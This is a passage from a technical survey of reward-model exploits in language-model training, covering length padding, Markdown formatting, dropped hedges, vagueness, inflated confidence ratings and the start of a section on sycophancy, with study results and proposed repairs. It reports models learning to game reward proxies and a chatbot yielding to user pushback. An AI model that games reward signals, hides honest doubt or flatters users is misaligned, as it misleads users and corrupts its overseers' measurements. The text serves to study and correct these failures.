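The closest available measurement comes from training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, 600 steps of GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, with no length penalty, increased the average answer length of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 192 tokens to 204 (95% interval 194 to 212). In the 2023 experiments, PPO more than doubled answer length on WebGPT. The smaller increase with GRPO is consistent with a weak length bias in the reward model, but the run also cut answers off at 256 tokens, which left them little room to grow.

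### When length is a merit

Longer answers are sometimes better. In the 2023 experiments, simulated annotators preferred the longest of eight samples to an ordinary one 57% of the time on technical questions, where an extra line of code or an explained error message can solve the reader's problem. On the other two datasets, the preference rate was not statistically significantly different from 50%.

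*Reward Bias Substitution* describes stronger evidence from Bu and colleagues (2025), who examined two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods lowered the correlation with length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Length had been a useful guide to what people wanted, at least on those prompts.

The same added text can also improve an answer in one respect and worsen it in others. In a 2026 experiment also described there, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a language model with GRPO against a checklist. Items that asked for something to be present carried 90% of the checklist's weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them. Judges who worked without the checklist rated the trained model's answers about one point higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but lower for factual correctness, relevance,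 conciseness and overall quality. This was a single training run, but it suggests how an exploit can develop from a real improvement. The longer answers did cover more, and the checklist gave little weight to the extra text's drawbacks for the reader.

Maths problems avoid some of this ambiguity because anyone can check the answer, but a correlation between reward and length still needs careful interpretation. In the padding test, wrong attempts averaged 184 words and correct ones 171. If ordinary samples follow the same pattern, a reward model that scored only correctness would show a small negative correlation with length. The values of −0.01 and −0.02 for two of the Skywork models could therefore result from scoring correctness well rather than from favouring short answers.

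Open-ended requests have no answer key, and the people or language models who judge the responses often prefer longer ones themselves. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an analysis by Findeis and colleagues (2025) in which a language model, told to favour the longer answer, reproduced 57% of the human votes in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. If such votes are used to measure true quality, some padding will count as an improvement, and the exploit will look smaller than it is.

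## Formatting: lists, bold text, emojis and other surface patterns

Chatbots usually write in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which double asterisks make a word bold and a hyphen at the start of a line makes a bullet point. The same explanation can come out as two paragraphs in one sample and as a numbered list with bold headings in the next. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined whether reward models favour the formatted version. They also planted a preference for formatting in a reward model and measured how far best-of-n and training each exploited it, a comparison researchers have rarely made for a single named exploit.

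### What judges and reward models favour

Zhang and colleagues examined length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are...". They first counted these patterns in existing preference data. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the rejected ones. For lists, the shares were 39% and 32%. The gap for bold text was wider in GPT-4's choices, where it appeared in 43% of preferred answers and 17% of rejected ones.

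These counts can't show that voters preferred the formatting itself, because the preferred answers in the Arena data were also a fifth longer, and longer answers have more room for lists. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on the automatic judges. They collected answers that contained a pattern and removed it without changing anything else, which gave them 200 pairs for each pattern. A judge with no preference would pick the formatted version half the time.

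| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% | 60% |
| ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% | 29% |
| OffsetBias-Llama-3-8B | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 31% |

The last three are reward models that return a score, so they could be used directly for best-of-n selection. Ties count as half a win. The paper's breakdown of wins and ties implies 71% rather than 76% for GPT-4 on lists. With 200 pairs, chance can move a result by about 7 points in either direction, so this test shows no clear preference by ArmoRM for or against lists or emojis.

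Bold text is the only pattern that all three reward models clearly favour. FsfairX scores the version without emojis higher in 85% of pairs, so selecting responses by its scores would tend to remove emojis. OffsetBias is FsfairX after further training on data meant to correct several other biases. It favours bold text less strongly than FsfairX does, but favours lists more strongly.

### Planting a preference

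The injection experiment started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored several answers to each prompt. Zhang and colleagues kept 71,600 pairs whose scores differed by more than one point and deleted the examples that contained the pattern they wanted to study. They added a few pairs whose answers differed only in the pattern, always marking the formatted version as preferred. They trained Llama-3-8B-it as a reward model on the mixture and gave it the controlled test.

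| Planted pairs as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Of 71,600 pairs, 0.14% is about 100 examples and 0.70% is about 500. About 100 examples were enough to teach a clear preference for lists, while a preference for bold text took a few hundred.

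The small numbers are less surprising because both answers in a pair have the same content, so the reward model can lower its loss on these pairs only by scoring the pattern higher. The other formatted examples had also been removed, so no badly written answer full of bold text was left to lower that score. Ordinary preference data contain such counterexamples, so a few hundred pairs that happen to favor the pattern would probably have a weaker effect in a normal dataset.

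To compare selection with training, Zhang and colleagues planted preferences for bold text and lists in one reward model, using 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. The model scored the bold version higher 83% of the time and the list version higher 80% of the time.

### Selection and training against the same reward model

For best-of-n, they sampled up to 256 answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-it. Between n = 1 and n = 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. They give exact figures only for these two endpoints. Their chart, which also covers n = 8, 32, 64 and 128, shows an upward trend for all four reward models tested, including the one without planted pairs.

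For training, they switched to Llama-3-8B-SFT, an earlier-stage model that rarely uses bold text. They trained it with PPO and with two versions of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the language model more likely to produce the better one and less likely to produce the worse one. For each prompt, they paired the best and worst of five samples, as scored by the reward model. Offline DPO drew all its samples from the starting model, on about 60,000 prompts. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds and drew new samples from the updated model in each.

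| Method | Starting model | Bold text, before and after | Lists, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256 | Llama-3-8B-it | 42.8% → 51.9% | 57.1% → 64.4% |
| Offline DPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 0.4% → 4.2% | 27.0% → 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 0.4% → 26.9% | 27.0% → 55.6% |
| PPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 0.4% → 22.7% | 27.0% → 46.9% |

All four rows used the same reward model, sampling temperature and sources of test prompts. The two DPO runs also used the same number of reward-model scores. But best-of-256 used a different starting model from the others, and Zhang and colleagues didn't match the methods on compute or KL divergence, so the table doesn't show that training is 70 times stronger.

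The starting share alone makes a fairer comparison partly possible. Bold text appears in 0.37% of Llama-3-8B-SFT's answers. Even if selection always picked a bold answer when one was available, and bold answers were equally likely for every prompt, it would need about 85 samples per prompt to match iterative DPO's 26.9%, and about 70 to match PPO. Best-of-5 could reach 1.8% at most, yet offline DPO, which learned from sets of five, reached 4.2%. The same bound is not very informative for lists, because three samples could be enough.

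The gap between training and best-of-n sampling is smaller when both start from the same model. Zhang and colleagues also ran offline DPO from Llama-3-8B-it, and bold text and lists both became more common with all four reward models. In their chart, no trained model is much above 65% for bold text or 70% for lists. Training therefore raised bold text by at most about 20 points, compared with 9 for best-of-256.

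Fresh samples seem to increase formatting bias more than extra data does. After its first round of 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO showed about as much formatting bias as offline DPO did after 60,000. The rest of its bias developed in later rounds, when the model was already producing more answers with bold text for the reward model to select from.

None of this shows that the answers became worse. Iterative DPO raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 10% to 33%. However, the judge is a version of GPT-4, which favours bold text, and the adjustment corrects only for length. Tests with answer keys are more trustworthy, and their scores changed little. Accuracy on GSM8K went from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO and to 73.6% with PPO, while accuracy on harder maths problems stayed within a percentage point of 30%.

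### Why selection finds formatting early

A reward model's bonus for bold text can be large enough to decide matched pairs but too small to outweigh the differences in content between ordinary samples. This may explain why a reward model that prefers bold text in 83% of matched pairs raised the share of responses with bold text by only 9 points with 256 samples. If bold text were equally common on every prompt and scores were normally distributed, a bonus of about 0.13 standard deviations would account for the whole increase. About a third of the increase would appear with 4 samples, and half with 8.

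Another possible explanation is that the format depends on the prompt. Llama-3-8B-it may use bold text every time it writes a recipe and never when it translates a sentence, so on many prompts selection would have no difference in format to choose between. The published shares are averages over prompts and are consistent with both explanations. Counting how often format varies among answers to the same prompt would show which is correct.

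When a model's formatting varies between samples, it takes very few samples to find a format the reward model prefers. Suppose a model uses bold text in 43% of its answers to a hard question and answers correctly 1% of the time. Two samples have a 67% chance of including an answer with bold text, but it takes 69 samples to have an even chance of a correct one. Zhang and colleagues argue that formatting is also easier to change than content during training. Bolding key terms also raises the reward on every prompt, while learning one more fact helps with only a few.

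Reward models can also detect formatting with little processing. *SteerRM* (2026) identifies internal features that respond to bold markers in the early layers of reward models, and the same features transfer from one reward model to another. Judging whether a proof is correct takes much more processing, so a reward model's signal about format is probably less noisy than its signal about quality.

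### Surface cues in 2026

Newer tests set style against correctness. The benchmark RM-Bench, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) used it to test a 70-billion-parameter reward model that led the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2025. The model picked the right answer 93% of the time when that answer had the richer style, but only 52% when the wrong answer did. Length accounts for some of this drop, because only one of the three pairings that give the wrong answer the richer style changes the Markdown alone. The other two differ in length.

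*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) built a similar test from real votes. It selected Arena pairs in which people had rejected the longer answer even though it had at least as much Markdown. Five reward models agreed with the voters between 20% and 51% of the time. This selection makes the models look worse than they are, because any judge that had correctly learned that people usually like structure would do badly on the exceptions. Still, some of the error was easy to remove. Editing the final scoring layer of RM-Mistral-7B raised its agreement from 20% to 56%.

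These tests all start with a list of suspected patterns. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead trained a language model to read two scored answers and propose, in words, which trait made the reward model score one higher. They check each proposal by editing the answers. Adding the trait to the lower-scored answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored answer should lower its score. Fewer than half of the proposals pass both checks.

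To look for exploits, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept only proposals that passed both checks and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. Another language model merged what was left into six mechanisms:

- padding that repeats the same content
- polished or technical wording
- restating the user's own details
- mentioning uses or topics beyond the question
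- more assertive phrasing, such as "should" in place of "can"
- adding a precise range of uncertainty

None of the mechanisms concerns bold text or lists, but a broader inventory that He and colleagues made from 100 other pairs did include a preference for "explicit structural organization". One of their examples asked for three animals to be sorted into predators and prey, and adding bullet points or labels raised an answer's score by 1.2. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that gives the answer a 77% chance of being preferred to the version without them. Fifty pairs are enough to suggest mechanisms but too few to show how common they are, and RM-Mistral-7B dates from 2024.

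He and colleagues then used the mechanisms they had found to repair three reward models. GPT-4o added each mechanism to answers that people had already rejected, and a second GPT-4o call checked that the preferred answer was still better. For RM-Mistral-7B this produced 775 pairs, which they mixed with 775 ordinary pairs for further training. As a control, they trained the same reward model on 1,550 ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks of superficial or misleading answers.

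| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

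On RewardHackBench, the control, which used ordinary pairs alone, produced 6.0 of RM-Mistral-7B's 8.5 points of improvement. It did slightly better than the targeted mixture in the benchmark's surface-cue and style categories. The targeted pairs have a clearer advantage on JudgeBiasBench, except for the Skywork model, which barely changed on either. Accuracy on a general benchmark changed by less than 2 points in every case.

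A better score on prepared pairs doesn't guarantee better answers under best-of-n. Liu and colleagues checked their own repair by using the edited RM-Mistral-7B in both best-of-n and GRPO. A separate language model judged that both methods produced less needless verbosity and flattery at similar quality.

### When structure helps the reader

Reward models may be right to favour lists, since numbered steps make instructions easier to follow and bullet points help readers find a single item. The best evidence comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which compared the choices of reward models and people on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one trait. The reward models strongly favoured the versions with lists, and people chose them about as often. The two disagreed on only 12.6% of these pairs, compared with more than half when the trait was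 unnecessary jargon. Further training to discourage lists increased the disagreement to 17.3%.

By that standard, a preference for lists is barely an exploit. But the prompts were short questions from Chatbot Arena, which often suit a list, and a quick choice between two answers doesn't test what the reader understood or remembered. Even if people and a reward model both prefer lists, the model may give them too much weight. Both can prefer the tidier of two correct answers, while only the reward model prefers a tidy wrong answer to a plain correct one. Pairs with equal content can't reveal this error, but RM-Bench's unfavourable pairings test for it.

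Separating format from content is easy for bold text, because a script can delete the asterisks. Turning a list into prose requires rewriting, and a language model that rewrites an answer may also smooth its wording or drop a detail. In one example Zhang and colleagues give of formatting reversing GPT-4's preference, the formatted version is also missing a sentence. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce this problem with a double rewrite. A language model turns the original into a list, then turns that list back into prose, and the reward model scores the two rewrites. Because both versions are rewrites, the side effects of rewriting largely cancel.

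## Hedging, vagueness and self-assessed confidence

A chatbot that isn't certain when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened can answer in several ways. It can hedge, as in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it was 1932", which makes a definite claim and warns the reader to check it. It can be vague, as in "It dates from an important period in the city's growth", which claims too little to be proved wrong. It can also rate its own confidence, as in "1932. Confidence: high", which is useful only if answers with high ratings are right more often than answers with low ones. In tests so far, reward models have given much lower scores to hedged answers, slightly higher scores to vague ones, and higher scores to answers with high confidence ratings, whether or not those answers were right.

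### Admitted doubt

A hedge costs the reader little when the answer is right and helps when it is wrong. Fein and colleagues therefore propose that a reward model that knows the subject should rank four versions of an answer like this:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

They tested the ranking on multiple-choice questions from four sources: school maths, exam questions in 57 subjects, general-knowledge questions with plausible wrong answers, and a mixture of reasoning tasks. The direct version of each answer reads "The answer is X", and the hedged version reads "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The five reward models are the same as in the length-padding test. The table averages their results over the four sources, and its first column is the accuracy for hedged answers plus the published drop.

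| Reward model | Direct correct answer beats direct wrong one | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong one | Drop, in percentage points | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer without the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 40.1% | 9.4 | 33.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 30.6 | 5.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 23.1 | 12.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 22.6 | 26.3% |
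| Skywork-Llama-8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 27.1 | 5.4% |

Hedging the correct answer lowers the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, from 66% to 44%, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Three of the five models score the hedged correct answer below a wrong one more often than not. DeBERTa's accuracy drops the least, but it was already near chance without the hedge.

The last column compares two wrong answers that differ only in the hedge, so an ideal reward model would prefer the hedged one 100% of the time. All five reward models prefer the direct one on average, and in nineteen of the twenty combinations of reward model and source. The exception is the AllenAI model on the general-knowledge questions, where it scores the hedged answer higher 63% of the time.

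Penalizing a hedge would be defensible if the reward model did it only when it could identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues tested this by splitting the questions according to whether the reward model ranked the direct answers correctly. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct form of the correct answer 98% of the time when it ranked them correctly and 94% of the time when it ranked them wrongly, so the penalty hardly depended on whether its ranking was right.

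These are short answers in which a single stock phrase makes up most of the text. In a 300-word explanation, one clause expressing doubt should have less effect on which sample is selected, because the samples also differ in content, length and layout.

### What selection does to hedges

If the reward model always scores a hedged answer below a direct one, best-of-n returns a hedged answer only when all n samples are hedged. If the language model hedges a share p of its answers, this happens with probability pⁿ. On a hard question where it hedges 90% of the time, 66% of selected answers are hedged at n = 4, 19% at n = 16 and about 0.1% at n = 64. Removing a common phrase takes fewer samples than bringing out a rare one.

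This can happen while accuracy improves. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 60% of the time, and hedges in 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Suppose also that the reward model scores direct answers higher than hedged ones, whether or not they are right.

| | One sample | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 73% |
| Hedged | 26% | 0.5% |
| Wrong and not hedged | 20% | 27% |
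| Share of wrong answers that carry a hedge | 50% | 1% |

Accuracy rises because this model's direct answers are more likely to be correct. But readers also see more wrong answers with no warning, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would see only the improvement. The extra right answers are probably worth the lost warnings in a quiz, but the warnings may matter more when the question is about drug doses.

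### Vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues define the bias toward vagueness as a preference for many broad statements over a few specific ones. They illustrate it with two answers about the benefits of exercise. The specific one explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one mentions weight, body composition, health and well-being, without explaining any of them.

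Their test used 100 questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. People had written 78 of the questions, and the team generated the rest. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, as in their test of lists. It first made the answer touch on more topics in less depth, then made the result concrete again at roughly the same length. Four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, scored the two rewrites.

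The reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time on average. The human judges chose it much less often, though the paper shows their rate only in a bar chart. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also chose the vague version more often than people did.

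The disagreement with people is the stronger result, because with 100 questions, chance could move a single reward model's 61% by about 10 points either way, which could bring it close to an even split. But the human judgments may be biased. The questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors did the judging, and they probably recognised which answers GPT-4o had made vague.

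Some of the preference for vague answers may be a preference for their format. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' printed example, the specific answer is in paragraphs, while the vague one is a bulleted list of eight headings with a summary at the end. An instruction to cover more topics briefly tends to produce a list, and several reward models score lists higher. The test didn't hold formatting fixed, so it can't separate the effect of vagueness from the effect of formatting.

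It's also unclear why reward models prefer vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so judges penalise them less. But when they counted vague answers in 2,500 training pairs, only the rejected answer was vague in 45.8% of pairs, and only the chosen answer in 2.1%. A reward model trained on those pairs should penalise vagueness. The count may be unreliable, because the labelling prompt told GPT-4o which answer was chosen before asking whether each was vague. Still, even a much smaller gap in the same direction would leave the preference unexplained.

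To reduce the preference for vague answers, the team took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to be vague, and trained the reward models further on 1,000 such pairs. The rate at which the models chose vague answers fell by 30 points (95% interval 17 to 43), and their disagreement with people fell by 23 points (9 to 36). Their scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

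### Why doubt loses and vagueness gets through

Reward models penalize "I'm not sure" but let a vaguer answer through, even though the hedged answer tells the reader more. One likely reason is that hedges are easier to detect. They use a small stock of phrases, usually near the claim they qualify, and the repair described below shows that a single direction in a reward model's internal state captures much of its response to them. Vagueness has no such phrases, so to detect it a reward model has to determine how little the sentences rule out.

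The other reason is that specific answers risk visible mistakes. If an answer makes three checkable claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, it has a 27% chance of containing at least one error. A vague answer with no checkable claims avoids that risk. A judge who subtracts points for visible errors and gives little credit for detail will prefer the vague answer whenever the specific one contains an error. The same judge may read a hedge as a sign of weakness. This is only a plausible account, and the training counts above don't support its claim about vagueness.

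The two studies also used different reward models. The four in the vagueness test belong to an earlier Skywork generation than the three Fein and colleagues used, so neither study shows that a single reward model does both.

The preference against hedged wrong answers is much stronger than the preference for vague ones. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt have a trait, and the matched-pair results hold for ordinary samples. Under best-of-2, a 61% preference for vague answers would raise their share from 50% to 55.5%. Skywork-Llama-8B's 5.4% score for hedged wrong answers would cut the share of hedges among wrong answers from 50% to about 28%. Selection should therefore remove expressions of honest doubt well before it makes answers noticeably vaguer.

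### A confidence score at the end of the answer

Developers sometimes ask a language model to rate its own confidence, which makes the rating easy to read and check. A model is *well calibrated* if these ratings match its results, so that about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked whether reward models encourage overconfidence.

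They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, added an instruction that explained a confidence scale from 0 to 10, and appended a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. In one condition, they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a high score and one with a low score. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, both for answers that the benchmark marks as better and for those it marks as worse. The two models in the main test were ArmoRM, which also appeared in the formatting tests, and a language model trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as reward scores.

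In another condition, the better answer had the low score and the worse answer the high one. The reward models then chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores. The scores were random and carried no information about quality, so they should not have affected the choice. Leng and colleagues give these results as charts, without exact figures.

In an invented case with n = 4 and the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a high rating adds 0.5 to the proxy score and a low one subtracts 0.2.

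| Answer | Score without the rating | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney. Confidence: low | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sydney. Confidence: high | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Canberra. Confidence: low | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Melbourne. Confidence: medium | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first two answers make the same mistake, but the more confident one scores 0.7 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the reward model predicts that a judge would prefer it to the other 67% of the time. Best-of-4 sampling returns this more confident answer. Without the confidence ratings, the reward model would have given the highest score to Canberra, the correct answer.

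Selection can ruin calibration without changing a single answer. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to any one question, and half of its answers are right. It says "high" in 80% of its samples when it is right and in 20% when it is wrong, and "low" otherwise. If the reward model always prefers "high", the winners look like this:

| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
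| Winners that say "high" | 50% | 79% | 99% |
| Correct among those that say "high" | 80% | 63% | 51% |

A "high" rating that was right four times out of five is hardly better than a coin toss at n = 16, because a wrong answer can get that rating from just one overconfident sample in sixteen, and there is a 97% chance of at least one.

### Does the preferred rating follow knowledge?

A preference for high confidence ratings would do less harm if it were stronger on answers the reward model can score reliably. Fein and colleagues tested whether it is, using the words "low", "medium" and "high" because some models favour particular numbers on a 0-to-10 scale. They recorded whether a reward model gave the correct option the highest score, and which confidence word it preferred on that option. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, before and after a repair at three strengths.

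| Reward model | Unchanged | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The best unchanged model reaches a correlation of 0.35, so the confidence level it prefers is only loosely related to its knowledge. The correlation can be low because a reward model prefers "high" on every question, whatever its knowledge, or because it has very little knowledge. Fein and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's near-zero result to the second cause.

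The correlation is also limited evidence about selection, because it relates the confidence rating a reward model prefers on the correct answer to whether that model would have found the answer by itself. Best-of-n can fail when a wrong answer scores higher with a high confidence rating than with a low one, which is the comparison Leng and colleagues made. A reward model could show a fairly good correlation and still do badly on that comparison.

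### Removing the preference from the reward model

The repair in the table works on the reward model's internal state, so it needs no retraining. Just before computing a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, the vector h. To find the part that responds to hedging, Fein and colleagues averaged this vector over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct answers, and scaled the difference to length 1. Call the result p. They then took each new answer's component along p out of its vector:

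$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

At strength α = 1, the repair removes the entire component of h along p. If the final score is a weighted sum with weights w, the repair changes it by −α(p·h)(w·p), so the change is largest for answers that lie far along the hedging direction. For confidence ratings, the repair uses a separate direction for each of the three words and removes all three together.

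At full strength, the repair cut the average drop in accuracy from hedging a correct answer from 22.6 percentage points to about zero. It also uncovered some information in Skywork-Llama-8B's scores about when the model was likely to be wrong, which the penalty on hedges had hidden. The model's preference for the direct form fell from 98% to 65% on questions it ranked correctly, and from 94% to 39% on questions it ranked wrongly, so it now favoured the hedge on the questions it got wrong. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by less than one point for four of the models and fell by 2.2 points for DeBERTa.

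Fein and colleagues also tested natural text from that benchmark. They collected 257 cases in which the repair changed which answer a reward model preferred, and asked GPT-5.1 to rate the uncertainty expressed in each answer from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.3 and the previously preferred ones 2.4. The difference is small but too consistent to be chance, which suggests that the direction captures more than the stock phrase used to define it.

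For confidence ratings, the right strength differs between models. Full strength raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but cut Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13. Fein and colleagues expected this, because if a reward model is already fairly well calibrated, its response to "high" contains real information about the answer, which is lost when the whole direction is removed. A strength of 1.5 does worse because it reverses the component along p instead of removing it. Anyone who uses the repair therefore needs questions with known answers to choose the strength, and should test the choice on different questions.

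Leng and colleagues proposed two other repairs. One trains the reward model further, on answers with random confidence scores attached, to prefer high scores on the better answer of each pair and low scores on the worse one. The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, computes the reward r̂ of what remains, and then adjusts it:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

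Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and r̄ is a running average of recent rewards. High confidence raises the reward of an above-average answer and lowers that of a below-average one. In the example, we can count "low" as 0.2 and "high" as 0.8, and take r̄ as the average over the four samples. The Canberra answer then gets 0.72 and the confident Sydney answer gets 0.49, and best-of-4 returns Canberra.

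That calculation averages over answers to one prompt. Leng and colleagues designed the method for training, where the average runs over many prompts, and a reward model's scores aren't comparable between prompts. A wrong answer to a prompt that draws high scores could count as above average and receive a bonus for confidence. Best-of-n avoids this because all its samples answer the same prompt.

### What training and selection do to calibration

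The closest measurements come from training. Leng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with PPO twice against an uncorrected reward model. One run used ordinary prompts, and the other added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped by stated confidence. The table gives this error, with accuracy in brackets, on tests where the model reasoned before answering.

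| Test | Before PPO | After PPO | After PPO with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44 (55%) | 26 (74%) | 26 (74%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 19 (71%) | 18 (74%) | 27 (72%) |
| TruthfulQA | 44 (42%) | 47 (41%) | 55 (41%) |
| Professional knowledge | 46 (42%) | 43 (46%) | 55 (43%) |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but in their table this model's calibration error fell in nine of twelve cases, across six tests and two ways of prompting. Better accuracy explains much of this. On GSM8K the error fell by 18 points while accuracy rose by 19, as would happen if the model stayed almost completely confident and was right more often.

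The run with confidence requests is stronger evidence because it is the only one in which the reward model scored confidence statements during training. The error rose above its starting level in nine of the twelve cases. On TruthfulQA it rose by 11 points while accuracy fell by only one, so higher stated confidence is the likely cause. The paper's adjusted reward lowered the TruthfulQA error to 33 and raised accuracy to 47%. Changes in a second model, Mistral-7B, were smaller and included both increases and decreases.

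Training doesn't always raise stated confidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B left confidence at its starting level, and it rose only when a length penalty was added.

These figures don't carry over directly to best-of-n, because selection can return a high confidence rating only if at least one sample already has one. Fein and colleagues' best-of-n test covers only length. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends that anyone who repairs a reward model also report how stated confidence shifts under best-of-n or training, using at least two reference models. An experiment could score 64 answers to each of several hundred questions with known answers. The weights used earlier for the winner's length would then give, for every n up to 64, the share of winners with a "high" rating and how often those winners are right. It would be best to ask for the confidence rating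 in every sample and to score the answers both with and without it. The difference between the two resulting curves would show how much of the damage comes from the rating itself.

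## Flattery and agreement with the user

A chatbot may give a less accurate response to please its user. If a user shares a poem and says she wrote it, the chatbot may praise it more warmly than if a stranger had written it. If she says she thinks muscle turns into fat without exercise, it may agree. And if it has correctly told her that China grew the most rice in 2020, and she replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it may apologise and name India instead.

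Researchers use *sycophancy* for praise, agreement with a false belief and giving way under pushback, but these behaviours don't always increase or decrease together. Praise, agreement and changing an answer can also be appropriate. A user's poem may be good, the user may be right, and a chatbot that never changed its answer when challenged would be useless. The exploit is a higher score for agreeing when the user is wrong, or for praise based on the user's feelings rather than the poem's quality.

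### Selection and training in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found all three behaviours in five chatbots of the time. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it hadn't made on 98% of questions. They then tested whether the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 encouraged such behaviour, using three measures:

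- *Feedback sycophancy*: how much more positive the chatbot's comments on an argument are when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
- *Answer sycophancy*: how far the chatbot's accuracy shifts when the user tentatively suggests an answer.
- *Mimicry*: how often the chatbot analyses a famous poem under the wrong poet's name because the user gave that name, although it can identify the real poet.

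For best-of-n, "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" sampled 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, and used the reward model to select from subsets of up to 32. For reinforcement learning, it took the same measurements at successive points in Claude 2's training, and repeated them on an older 52-billion-parameter model with a different reward model.

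| Form | Best-of-n | Training of Claude 2 | Training of the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Trend shown only in a chart | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

They didn't test pushback under either method.

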